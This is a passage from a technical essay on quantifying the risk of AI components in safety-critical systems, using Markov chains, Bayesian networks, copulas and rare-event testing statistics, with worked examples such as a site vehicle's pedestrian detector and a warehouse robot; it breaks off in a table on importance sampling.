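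*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepDECS, a method that uses the same kind of table to design a controller that meets stated requirements despite the perception component's errors. For the slow, empty site vehicle, an engineer could set a maximum chance of not stopping in time and have a program look for the braking rule within that limit that gives the fewest false alarms. If the maximum were 1%, braking at the first detection would qualify, with a 0.53% chance of not stopping in time, but waiting for two detections in a row would not (12.2%). Such a controller depends even more on the table than an ordinary one does, because an error in the table can lead the program to choose the wrong rule.

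### Conditions that the states leave out

The calculation assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the modelled state. If the analyst leaves light out of the vehicle's states, the chain repeats the pooling error from an earlier section. Making light part of the state corrects this. It increases the number of approach states from three to six, and the vehicle has a 2% probability of starting in one of the three low-sun states.

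The analyst must also decide how light changes during an encounter. So far it has stayed constant. Suppose instead that lorries keep passing between the sun and the camera, so that before each new frame there is a 50% chance that the light stays as it was and a 50% chance that it is drawn afresh, with low sun again having a 2% share. In low sun, the next frame then also has low sun with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.51. Working backward through the larger chain gives these results:

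| How light behaves during an encounter | Average miss rate per frame | Impact at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn afresh for every frame | 11% | 0.13% |
| Half likely to be drawn afresh | 11% | 0.26% |
| Constant | 11% | 0.53% |

All three rows have the same per-frame accuracy. A confusion matrix cannot show which row is right, because it discards the order of the frames. Testers who keep the order can check for a hidden condition by comparing the detector's miss rate in frames that follow a miss with its miss rate in frames that follow a detection. With constant light, these rates are 15.5% and 10.4%. They would be equal if light had no lasting effect.

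Watson, Alur and colleagues applied this repair to TaxiNet in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025). They built separate tables for bright and dark images. The network's heading accuracy was 91% on bright images and 54% on dark ones. They calculated the chance that the aircraft breaks a limit during two periods of 20 steps each. The figures below are worst cases, assuming a probability of at least 90% that the aircraft starts on the centre line and pointing straight.

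| Light in the two periods | Chance of breaking a limit |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One pooled table for both | 30.7% |

The pooled table gives ten times the aircraft's actual risk in bright light and a little over half its actual risk in the dark. If 90% of an airport's taxiing took place entirely in bright light and the rest entirely in the dark, the risk would be at most 0.9 × 3.0% + 0.1 × 55.1% = 8.2%. Pooling would overestimate this risk almost fourfold, whereas it underestimated the risk for the site vehicle. The order of the light and dark periods also matters, probably because a dark period leaves the aircraft in a position from which it may still break a limit after the light improves.

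Watson and colleagues keep the calculation short by summarising each period once. Let b₁ list the chance of an error during the first period from each starting state, and let A₁ hold the chances of ending that period in each of the safe states. For two periods in a row,

b₁₂ = b₁ + A₁b₂

The aircraft either breaks a limit in the first period, or stays within the limits then and breaks one in the second. Calculating the summaries for TaxiNet took 80 seconds on a laptop, after which any sequence of bright and dark periods needed very little further computation.

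The amount of data limits these models before computing power does. TaxiNet's distance and heading bands make only 15 safe states, but the 11,108 images included 398 from the rarest distance band. Dividing those among ten combinations of light and weather would leave about 40 for each. Every added condition multiplies the number of rows to estimate, and the worst conditions usually have the fewest images.

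Someone also has to identify the relevant conditions. Watson and colleagues assume that a domain expert can list them and supply data for each, and that errors then depend only on the condition and the state. This seems reasonable for light on a taxiway, but the expert would have to think of a dirty lens, wet tarmac or a new type of marking before the model could include it.

### Test data and forgotten states

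A table with the right rows can still have the wrong numbers. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images are independent samples of what the camera will see in use, and that the mix of images stays the same. If testers photograph people in bright jackets and the site later stops requiring them, the row for "person ahead" is out of date. Testing on more images of people in bright jackets would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

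*Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (Fan and Lin, 2025) describes a system that responds to such changes while a robot is running. The system periodically checks its perception network for a shift in the inputs, repairs the network, measures its errors again and calculates a new controller. It has two perception components, so the robot can keep working during a repair. The paper reports that the system performed better than baseline methods in a case study on collision avoidance. The approach depends on detecting the shift and obtaining correct labels for the new data, which may be difficult for a vehicle that meets a few dozen people a day.

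A missing state can distort the results more than a wrong number, because it removes whole paths. The six-state chain can't express the rule that the vehicle brakes after two detections in a row, because its states don't include whether the previous frame contained a detection. An analyst who knows the rule will notice this and add the information. The missing information would have been harder to notice in a model of the Uber software in Tempe. A chain that included only the woman's true position and her current label would have implied that a corrected label led to a corrected prediction. To represent the crash, the state would also have needed to include how many of her earlier positions the software still stored. The hazard analysis in the previous section is a good source of such states.

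Zeros in the table also remove paths from the chain. The network did not report "right" for any of the 2,101 images in which the aircraft pointed left, so that error has probability zero in the chain. But if the true rate were 0.14%, the chance of seeing no examples in 2,101 independent images would be about 5%. At that rate, the error could well occur over thousands of taxiing runs.

### Intervals in place of single numbers

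An analyst can allow for limited data by giving each entry in the table a range. Suppose a site trial records 50 frames of people in low sun, and the detector misses the person in 30. The estimate is 60%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 74%. If we hold the ordinary-light rate at 10%, the chance of a full-speed impact per encounter lies between

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.45³ ≈ 0.28%

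and

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.74³ ≈ 0.9%

With 500 such frames and the same share of misses, the range would shrink to roughly 0.44% to 0.63%. If each encounter yields three frames and 2% of encounters have low sun, the smaller sample takes about 830 encounters to collect and the larger one about 8,300.

Propagating intervals through a chain with loops is harder. For TaxiNet, PRISM calculated a single probability over a horizon of 30 steps in under a tenth of a second. The tool that Păsăreanu and colleagues used for confidence intervals couldn't get beyond a horizon of four steps within two hours. They also had to leave out the transitions with zero observations, for which intervals would be among the most informative.

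Later studies put the intervals into the model from the start. A Markov decision process is a Markov chain in which some choices have no assigned probability, and the model checker finds the choices that give the worst or best result. In an interval Markov decision process, the transition probabilities can also take any value within a range. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (August 2025) uses this kind of model for pairs of true and estimated states. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests another version on a car that brakes for an obstacle.

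They first divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, count the detections in each, and compute a confidence interval for each bin's detection rate. To be 95% confident that the intervals for 100 bins are all correct, they require 99.95% confidence for each, which makes every interval about 1.8 times as wide. Finally, they widen the intervals again because the detection rate changes within a bin.

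The last step creates a trade-off, which one of their test cases illustrates. They specified an artificial detector whose success rate falls smoothly from 62% at 30 metres to 38% at 40 metres. If a single bin covers this stretch, its interval has to be extended by 24 percentage points in each direction. A bin from 34 to 36 metres needs an extension of only 5 points, but it contains only a fifth of the data, so its confidence interval is more than twice as wide.

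For a more realistic test, Cleaveland and colleagues used the CARLA driving simulator and the YOLO11 object detector. They built the tables from 181,000 images collected in 500 approaches to a parked car. In 500 separate runs, the car started 50 metres away at 20 m/s, and it failed to stop in time in 330 of them. The intervals from their full method contained the true rate for every bin width they tried. Without the final widening, the intervals contained it only for small bins. A baseline that used single estimates, based on a 2023 method from Badithela's team, never contained it.

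This is good evidence against using single estimates, though it comes from one simulated scene with one kind of obstacle. The guarantee also requires that the detection rate vary within a bin by no more than a fitted curve predicts, and that each image be an independent trial, as the confidence intervals assume. But each approach supplied about 360 images of the same car, roughly a tenth of a second apart. If the detector fails on one image, it will often fail on the next for the same reason, so the images provide less information than the same number of independent trials would.

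Worst-case ranges can also stand in for conditions whose frequency nobody knows. If the site owner has no idea how often the sun is low, the model checker has to assume that it always is, and the chance of a full-speed impact becomes 21.6%. That is 41 times the earlier figure and useless for deciding whether to run the vehicle at noon. If the owner can at least show that low sun occurs in 1% to 5% of encounters, the range narrows to 0.3% to 1.2%. Watson and colleagues ran into the same loss of precision. For an unknown sequence of k bright and dark periods, and suitable starting positions, they proved a bound of

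1 − (1 − 0.306)ᵏ

After five periods it has already reached 84%.

Another approach lets the component report a set of possible states when its estimate is uncertain. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), the available actions depend on this set, and each state of the model combines the true state with the reported set. Limiting the actions can prevent the controller from acting on a doubtful estimate, but including the sets makes the model grow very quickly with the number of true states. With 15 true states, there are 15 × 15 = 225 combinations of a true state and a single estimate, and 15 × 2¹⁵ = 491,520 combinations of a true state and a set. A modern model checker can handle half a million states, but 30 true states would give about 32 billion.

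### Free text

All these methods assume that the component has a finite and fairly short list of possible outputs. The size of the neural network doesn't matter, because the table records only the network's outputs. A language model can write far too many different texts to list, so an analyst has to group them before building a table.

This is feasible if the next step uses only a small part of the text. Suppose a language model drafts work orders for a plant, and the maintenance software reads only the valve number. Four columns may be enough: the right valve, a wrong valve, a number that doesn't exist, and no number. The rows could distinguish clear fault reports from ambiguous ones. The rest of the calculation is the same as for the vehicle.

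If a technician reads the whole order, the grouping becomes less reliable. She may question a wrong valve number in a confused paragraph but accept it in a convincing one. Putting both in the same column assumes she catches them equally often. Splitting the column requires deciding what counts as convincing, and each split leaves fewer examples for each estimate.

Someone also has to sort the texts, and at any scale this will probably be another language model with errors of its own. Suppose that 1% of orders name a wrong valve. A sorting model flags 90% of these, but it also flags 2% of the good orders. It will flag

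0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 2.9%

of all orders, so a table based on its counts would overstate the error rate nearly threefold. People can correct for this by checking a sample to measure how often the sorter is wrong, provided they can recognise a wrong valve themselves.

Memory limits the use of state models more than the number of outputs does. The site vehicle's detector processes each frame separately, whereas a language model writing a ten-step repair plan uses all the earlier steps as input for the next one. If it writes the wrong valve in step two, it is much more likely to write the same wrong valve in step seven. A strict Markov chain would need a state for every possible text so far. Analysts can instead use a short summary, such as "the plan already includes a wrong valve," and check whether plans with the same summary go on to fail at similar rates. This may work well for a form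 with fixed fields, but there is no established list of what the summary must contain for a long conversation or an open-ended task.

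## Simulating multi-stage processes in which errors depend on one another

Monte Carlo simulation can use the exact size of a delay, whether ten minutes or three days, while a state model has to group delays into bands. An analyst gives each stage of a process a probability distribution for its delay, cost or error. A program then draws one value per stage, combines the values into a total, and repeats this thousands of times. If the total delay exceeds 30 hours in 5% of 10,000 runs, the estimated chance of such a delay is 5%, with a sampling error of about 0.2 percentage points. More runs reduce the sampling error but don't correct a wrong distribution.

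### What average losses leave out

Suppose that the industrial site has a warehouse where one AI component forecasts the next day's orders and another guides a picking robot. With invented numbers, the forecast goes badly wrong on 10% of days, the robot falls badly behind on 10% of days, and each failure costs 10 hours. The average loss is

0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 hours per day

whether or not the two failures have anything to do with each other. But the chance of losing 20 hours in one day depends on how often they coincide.

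| How the failures are related | Average loss | Chance of losing 20 hours | Average loss on the worst 5% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same day | 2 hours | 0% | 10 hours |
| Independent | 2 hours | 1% | 12 hours |
| Tend to coincide | 2 hours | 3.2% | 16.5 hours |
| Always on the same day | 2 hours | 10% | 20 hours |

If the lorries can wait at most 15 hours, only the 20-hour days matter, and the average contains no information about them. Paté-Cornell accepts that the average is useful to someone who cares about average losses, but calls it insufficient for anyone who gives more weight to the extremes.

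The last column shows the expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Financial analysts also use value at risk, the loss that 95% of cases don't exceed. Value at risk is 10 hours in each of the first three rows, so a manager using only that measure would see no difference between them.

### Joining distributions with a copula

A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into one, with a dependence that the analyst chooses. For two stages,

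F(x₁, x₂) = C(F₁(x₁), F₂(x₂))

where F₁(x₁) is the chance that the first stage loses at most x₁, F₂(x₂) is the same for the second stage, and C is the copula. The analyst can fit each stage to its own records and decide separately how the stages go together. In each run, the program draws a linked pair of percentiles from the copula and converts each into hours. If the percentile for picking is 95, for example, the program looks up the delay that picking exceeds on only 5% of days.

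The "tend to coincide" row uses a Gaussian copula, which takes its percentiles from two correlated bell curves, here with a correlation of 0.5. In this row, the robot falls behind on 32% of days with a bad forecast, compared with 10% if failures were independent.

The choice of copula matters most for rare failures. If each failure happened on only 1% of days, the robot would fall behind on 13% of the days with a bad forecast under the same Gaussian copula. This share keeps shrinking as the failures become rarer. Under a t-copula with the same correlation and four degrees of freedom, it levels off at about 25%. A Gaussian copula is therefore a poor choice if one event, such as a power cut, causes the worst days at both stages. The warehouse's records are unlikely to show which copula fits better, since a year of 250 working days would contain less than one joint failure on average under either.

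### The logistics simulation

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* applies these techniques to a hypothetical three-stage process of demand forecasting, warehouse picking and last-mile delivery. Without AI, forecasting errors have a standard deviation of 15%, picking takes 10 time units on average, and delivery takes about 3. With AI, each stage usually performs better but has a small chance of an extreme failure. The standard deviation of forecasting errors drops to 10% and the average picking time to 8, with a 2% chance of an extreme value at either stage.

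The simulation compares a process with no AI, one with AI only for picking, and one with AI at all three stages. A Gaussian copula links forecasting errors moderately to picking times, because too much or too little stock slows the pickers. It links picking more weakly to delivery. Adding AI can change these links as well as the stages themselves. A bad forecast may affect a robot less than it affects people, but errors may become more correlated if all three stages use AI.

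A second version replaces the copula with a Markov chain in which each stage works normally, has a minor failure or has a major one. AI makes minor failures less likely but adds a small chance of going straight to a major failure. The program then draws a cost that depends on the state.

| Version and measure | No AI | AI for picking only | AI at all stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula, average | 12.97 | 10.86 | 11.83 |
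| Copula, value at risk (95%) | 42.84 | 37.78 | 30.58 |
| Copula, expected shortfall (95%) | 50.45 | 44.82 | 63.09 |
| Markov chain, average | 39.57 | 40.36 | 43.94 |
| Markov chain, value at risk (95%) | 91.44 | 127.64 | 166.60 |
| Markov chain, expected shortfall (95%) | 129.83 | 165.64 | 210.77 |

In the copula version, using AI at all stages lowers the average by 9% and value at risk by 29%, but raises the expected shortfall by 25%. A company that checked only the first two measures would approve the change without knowing that it increases the average loss in the worst cases.

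The simulation's numbers are not very reliable. The no-AI average is almost exactly the plain sum of the three stages (0 + 10 + 3.1), so the simulation apparently adds a percentage error to two durations. A large negative forecasting error can then cancel out a slow delivery. Most of the fall in value at risk probably comes from the assumption that AI reduces ordinary forecasting errors. The AI forecaster's "extreme" errors average only 3.74%, which is less than its ordinary standard deviation of 10%, so they add no tail. The jump in expected shortfall must come from picking or delivery, but the paper doesn't give the parameters of their extreme failures.

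The two versions also differ on whether AI lowers the average loss and value at risk. Each version assumes its own costs, so they aren't two calculations of the same process, and nobody can trace the difference without the correlations and transition probabilities. The paper concludes that AI typically lowers average losses, but this is true only of the copula version. I would keep the design of the comparison, because replacing one stage at a time shows how much each change adds to the total risk, provided the inputs are good.

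### Borrowing data from similar processes

The simulation relies on assumptions about AI because few companies have long records of AI failures. To fill the gap, the paper proposes lookalike distributions, which borrow data from a comparable process until enough AI data are available. One version starts from records of picking robots without AI and adds a small probability ε of an extreme failure:

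F_AI(t) = (1 − ε) × F_robot(t) + ε × F_extreme(t)

where each F(t) is the chance that a job takes at most time t. Another version starts from the distribution of the component that the AI replaces. The analyst refits it as AI data arrive and tests whether its shape still matches them.

Engineers have long drawn on failure data from similar systems. Paté-Cornell gives the example of early US Navy submarines, whose reactors were the best source of experience for designers of the first nuclear power plants. Using that experience made sense because similar parts fail for similar physical reasons, which also justifies using failure records from other machines for the motors and grippers of a picking robot.

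Error distributions from older robots or human pickers are not a sound basis for simulating the new robot's vision component. An older robot that picks from fixed positions never confuses two boxes because they look alike, so its records contain no such errors. Human pickers do mix up boxes, but mostly independently of one another, whereas a hundred robots with the same software may all misread the same new label on the same morning. Even if the borrowed distribution gives the right error rate for one robot, the simulation can miss days when all the robots fail together.

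Borrowing from a lookalike is least reliable for extreme failures, because ε and the size of such failures come from expert judgement, and new data may take a long time to correct these estimates. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which the paper suggests, compares cumulative shares in the data with those in the assumed distribution. If a lookalike leaves out extreme failures that occur in 2% of runs, these shares differ by at most 2 percentage points. With n observations, the test usually detects only differences above about 1.36/√n, so it would need around 4,600 observations. Collecting them would take more than twelve years, because the simulated process runs once a day. A manager who reads the records of the longest delays will notice the problem much sooner.

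The paper also suggests asking a language model for synthetic data. Its sample prompt specifies that the forecaster is usually accurate but occasionally produces large outliers, so the output will largely repeat the assumption it is supposed to check. It is better to run the simulation with several values of ε. If an extreme failure causes a 200-hour loss, increasing ε from 0.5% to 2% raises its contribution to the average loss from 1 hour to 4. If that reverses the decision, the company needs its own data before it buys the robots.

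### Bayesian networks

A copula can make two failures coincide, but it contains no reason why they do. A Bayesian network includes the reason. It is a diagram in which each node is a variable, each arrow is a direct dependence, and each node has a table of probabilities for every combination of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. The arrows must not form a loop. The probability of any complete outcome is the product of one entry from each table:

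P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = Π P(Vᵢ | parents of Vᵢ)

In the warehouse, both AI components learned from past orders, so both may do badly on days with many new products. The network has arrows from "new products" to both "bad forecast" and "slow picking."

| Products | Share of days | Forecast goes badly wrong | Robot falls badly behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many new ones | 10% | 55% | 55% |
| Mostly familiar | 90% | 5% | 5% |

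Each failure still happens on 10% of days. The chance of both is

0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 3.25%

which is practically the same as with the Gaussian copula. But the network can also use new information about its cause. If the manager finds in the morning that the forecast was badly wrong, the chance that the day has many new products rises from 10% to

0.1 × 0.55 / 0.1 = 55%

and the chance that the robot will fall behind rises from 10% to 32.5%. If she then looks at the orders and finds only familiar products, it drops to 5%, despite the bad forecast.

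Test results can change the tables. Suppose an engineer guessed the 55% for picking, and the company gives that guess the same weight as 20 days of experience, 11 of them bad. It then tests the robot on 20 days with many new products, and the robot falls behind on five of them. The revised estimate is (11 + 5)/(20 + 20) = 40%, and the chance of a joint failure drops to 2.4%.

The direction of the arrows affects which remedies work. In this network, a better forecaster wouldn't make the robot faster. But bad forecasts might slow the robot down, for example by leading staff to put the wrong goods on the nearest shelves. An arrow would then run from "bad forecast" to "slow picking," and a better forecaster would help. Records of how often the two failures coincide fit either network equally well.

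*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) shows how a wrong causal reading can make a system worse. In its illustrative data, a camera system misses 5.5% of objects overall and fewer when the image is bright. An engineer who therefore brightened every image before the AI component processed it would raise the miss rate to 5.66%. Weather affects both brightness and detection, and once the calculation accounts for it, high brightness increases misses. Adjusting images to medium brightness instead lowers the miss rate to 5.39%.

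They also compared a network with a fault tree for a two-sensor system. The fault tree treated traffic, object size and occlusion (one object hiding another) as independent, while the network allowed heavy traffic to make occlusion more likely. When they ranked four conditions by how strongly a small change in each affected the chance of missing an object, occlusion came third in the fault tree and first in the network. The data were again illustrative, so the comparison shows that dependence can change priorities, but not how often it does in practice.

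Analysts don't always need to state causes. Where a company has enough data on all the variables together, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) models their joint distribution directly. Otherwise, it makes the dependencies explicit. In its example, fleet data show whether another vehicle is a car or a truck, and other sources give the range of masses for each type. The network connects the two datasets on the assumption that mass depends on nothing else once the type is known. Analysts can also combine a network with Monte Carlo simulation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this by drawing samples from a network for each attack scenario.

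### Networks with trained AI components

In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) built a network for a simulated platoon, in which automated vehicles follow a human-driven one at short distances. They trained a neural network on photographs of German traffic signs to read speed limits. A separate check, SafeML, measures how much a new image differs from the training images.

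The Bayesian network combines the sign reading and the SafeML result with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors. It outputs one of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure," each with a recommended action. If SafeML rates the image as too unfamiliar, the vehicle switches to a simpler form of cruise control, even if its speed and distance look safe.

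This includes AI failure in the same model as ordinary sensor failure, so the system can distinguish a doubtful sign reading from a bad distance measurement. However, the component can read an unfamiliar image correctly or misread a familiar sign. SafeML rejects an image if any of its three colour channels has a p-value of 0.01 or less. If those p-values are accurate, it will reject between 1% and 3% of ordinary images. A network needs the rates of both kinds of mistake before its output can serve as a probability of harm.

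Kupjetz, a researcher at a Fraunhofer institute, describes filling such tables from measured errors. His network for an autonomous ship takes its probabilities from the confusion matrix of a vision model trained on a public maritime dataset, with separate values for different objects and conditions. It estimates the share of operating situations in each of four severity categories. An analyst can adjust the visibility or add a safeguard and see how those shares change.

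One row can also rest on very little data. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested an object detector on a large collection of real road images and divided the results by weather and time of day. The detector found 65% of people overall and 58% on rainy nights. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found five out of 22. Their method starts each row with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives (5 + 1)/(22 + 2) = 25%, with a 95% range of roughly 10% to 44%. That range may be too narrow, because people in the same image aren't independent trials.

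Herd and colleagues deliberately model only one component. They consider a Bayesian network for a whole vehicle particularly difficult to build and maintain, and instead propose passing each component's results to the next as evidence. They leave the connection between components, where an error would propagate, to future work.

### Probabilities from experts

Most networks have table rows for which nobody has data. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which experts fill in the tables using fault trees and other risk analyses, and engineers later refine them with observations or simulations.

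The number of rows grows quickly. A node with ten yes/no causes needs 1,024 of them, and no expert can give 1,024 considered answers. *A hybrid method for holistic risk assessment of autonomous navigation control systems*, a study of autonomous ships, uses a shortcut called a leaky noisy-OR:

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − leak) × Π(1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the chance that cause i alone produces the failure, the product runs over the causes that are present, and the leak covers everything the model leaves out. Ten causes then need only 11 numbers, but the formula assumes that each cause acts independently of the others. If glare and a dirty lens each cause a miss 10% of the time and the leak is 1%, the formula gives 19.8% for both together. If glare on a dirty lens blinds the camera, the true figure may be close to 100%.

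Experts also tend to answer in words. Gote, Stockbrügger and Sill Torres (2025), in *Comparison of Fuzzy Bayesian Network Methods for maritime applications*, asked eight colleagues to supply the values for a network that predicts whether a ship will enter an offshore wind farm. The experts chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high." Three ways of combining their answers gave results within one percentage point of each other. But adding a conversion step that some earlier studies use for failure rates changed one result from 44.69% to 57.57%, using the same answers. The network contained no AI component, but the same problem would arise in one that did.

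Paté-Cornell recommends limiting experts to the parts of an analysis in which they have real experience, and letting them discuss their reasoning when they disagree. For AI risks, Jackson and colleagues report that people who know both AI and the affected field are scarce, and that researchers have begun to use language models as simulated experts. Some of the models' estimates correlate well with those of human experts, but that doesn't make them accurate, and a model that estimates the risks of AI may share the weaknesses it is supposed to assess.

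They also find that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, which is rarely justified. An expert who underestimates how badly new products affect the forecast may well underestimate their effect on the robot too. But ten parameters form 45 pairs, and guessing a correlation for each can add more uncertainty than it removes.

### Checking the result

The warehouse's owner can check part of the network within a year. Over 250 working days, the two failures should coincide about eight times if the tables are right, and two or three times if the failures are independent. Jackson and colleagues point out that for catastrophic AI failures, there are no past outcomes to compare with a model's predictions. They suggest testing how much the result changes when uncertain inputs vary. A stable result is less vulnerable to errors in those inputs, but it can still be wrong if the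 network lacks an important arrow.

They also suggest building several models with different assumptions. The models may give different estimates of a loss but the same best option, which is often enough for a decision. The rankings from the two versions of the logistics simulation partly match. In both, expected shortfall is worst when AI is used at every stage, but they differ on whether using AI only for picking is better than using none. The match on the first point is weak evidence, because the same author built rare, extreme AI failures into both versions.

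## Estimating harm that occurs only in rare circumstances

In the logistics simulation, the 2% chance of an extreme failure for the AI forecaster and picking robot was an assumption. A site owner would rather measure such a chance, but ordinary testing produces few rare events. Only 2% of the site vehicle's encounters with people happen in low sun, but these account for 82% of the cases in which the detector misses someone in all three frames.

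### Where exposure and error overlap

The risk from a circumstance depends on how often the system meets it and how badly the system performs in it. If we apply the operational-profile formula to whole encounters instead of single frames, each circumstance contributes

share of encounters × chance of three misses

Suppose that half of all encounters fall in low sun. The chance of missing a person in all three frames is then

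0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.216 ≈ 11%

compared with 0.53% before. The detector hasn't changed. Its miss rate per frame has roughly tripled, from 11% to 35%, while full misses have become 20 times as common.

Exposure to low sun can be higher than an estimate based on a weather log, even if the weather doesn't change. If the sun is low for 2% of the vehicle's working hours, the estimate would be 2%. But if a shift ends at that time and half of the day's pedestrians cross the yard then, half of the encounters happen in low sun. The analyst therefore has to base the estimate on how many pedestrians cross in low sun rather than on how long the sun is low.

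### A controller that acts only under stress

Some AI components work mainly in unusual states by design. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, present a controller for power grids that relieves overloaded lines by switching lines or changing connections inside substations. At each five-minute step, the system calculates the load on every line as a share of its limit and takes the highest value:

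Risk = max ρ_ℓ

The controller does nothing while the risk is below a set threshold. Once the risk reaches the threshold, one neural network predicts the highest line load that each permitted action would lead to. The system keeps the 64 or 512 actions (depending on the grid) with the lowest predicted loads, and a second network chooses among them.

The controller's operational profile therefore consists almost entirely of stressed grids. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grid is under stress 1% of the time, and that a network's predictions are badly wrong in 1% of calm states and 30% of stressed ones. A test on a typical year would give an error rate of 1.3%, but the error rate would be about 30% when the controller uses the predictions.

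Prediction errors increase in disturbed grids. In *Robustness Analysis of AI Models in Critical Energy Systems*, Dogoulis, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tested neural networks that calculate the flow of current and were trained only on intact grids. After a grid lost a single line, the networks' mean squared error was 8 to 70 times as high. Squaring exaggerates the change, so the typical error grew perhaps three- to eightfold. Adding grids with a missing line to the training data removed most of the increase. For one model on a small grid, the error after losing a line fell from 1.467 to 0.141 when 1% of the training examples had a missing line, and to 0.078 when 10% did.

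Dogoulis and Cordy trained their predictor on stressed states from the start. They tested the whole controller on three simulated grids, using five weeks of unseen data for each. It kept the smallest grid running for all five weeks. On the next, the average run lasted about six days out of seven. The largest grid also faced simulated attacks on up to three lines at once. The average run there lasted 36 hours, compared with 60 for a controller built for that grid and 9 for a standard learned one. The new controller could make only one change per step on this grid, although the rules allowed several, which explains part of the gap between it and the controller built for the grid.

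### How many trials a low failure rate requires

Five weeks without a blackout is encouraging, but it proves little about how often blackouts would occur. If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out a value of p with 95% confidence if it would have produced a clean record at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

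Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p this is about 3/p, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p. After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. With only five trials, the approximation is poor and the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45%, so the controller's five weeks without a blackout are compatible with a blackout in almost half of all weeks.

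To support a claim that its failure rate is below one in a million, the site vehicle would need about three million encounters without a failure. At 1,000 encounters a day, that would take more than eight years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million encounters. A software update would restart the count, unless the engineers could show that it left the relevant behaviour unchanged.

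The trials must also contain the same mix of circumstances as real use. Suppose the vehicle's testers run 1,000 encounters and will conclude that the failure rate is below 0.3% if they see no failures. The true rate is 0.53%, so they would reach this wrong conclusion only 0.5% of the time if the trials had the site's real mix of light. If they tested during a cloudy month, when the sun never dazzles the camera, they would reach it 37% of the time.

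In 1993, the NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that such testing could not establish the reliability expected of life-critical flight software. A common target was 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. By the rule above, showing that software meets it would take three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take 340 years. Butler and Finelli also rejected testing several versions to a modest standard and multiplying their failure rates. That calculation is valid only if the versions fail independently, and showing that joint failures are rare enough would take about as much testing as showing that a single version meets the target.

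Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year from Bayesian statistics. If every failure rate is equally plausible beforehand, and a system has run for a time t without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time s is

t / (t + s)

After a year without failures, the chance of another such year is one half, and the chance of a thousand more is about 0.1%. An assessor who wants to claim higher reliability needs strong evidence from other sources, such as how engineers built the system. An AI component usually lacks a complete specification to check it against, so its assessor depends even more on testing.

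### What driverless taxis have added

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same statistics to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet does no worse, it must drive

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. Measuring its death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Proving a small improvement over human drivers takes more still, and the full range extends from hundreds of millions of miles to hundreds of billions.

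By the end of June 2026, the American driverless taxi company Waymo had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. It reported 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That implies Waymo had about 185 such crashes and human drivers would have had about 1,026, which is more than enough for a reliable comparison.

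There are fewer data on serious injuries. Up to March 2026, Waymo counted 47 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than the roughly 50 it expected from human drivers, a reduction of 94%. With only about three crashes, chance alone could plausibly put the real reduction anywhere between 82% and 99%, even if the human benchmark is exactly right. This is still good evidence of a large improvement.

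The same miles provide much weaker evidence about deaths, since human drivers at the national rate would cause only about three deaths in 270 million miles. The national rate also includes country roads and motorways, whereas analysts have criticised the Waymo data for covering only urban roads that the company had mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo added about 50 million miles between March and June, and at that pace it would take more than 40 years to reach 8.8 billion miles.

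I think Kalra and Paddock's argument has held up for deaths, but the fleet is now large enough to settle the matter for ordinary injuries in the places where it drives. This evidence arrived after the cars were on public roads, so it couldn't have helped anyone decide whether to put them there. Even with an overall reduction of 82%, the cars could still do worse than people in some circumstance that makes up one mile in a thousand.

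### Importance sampling

A simulator can produce rare circumstances as often as the tester likes. Importance sampling uses this freedom and then corrects for it. The tester draws test cases x from a distribution q(x) that contains more dangerous cases than the real distribution P(x), and multiplies each failure by the weight

W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of all failures, divided by the number of tests.

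For the site vehicle, a tester could simulate 10,000 encounters and put half of them in low sun:

| Light | Real share | Share in the test | Weight | Expected full misses | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 50% | 1.96 | 5 | 9.8 |
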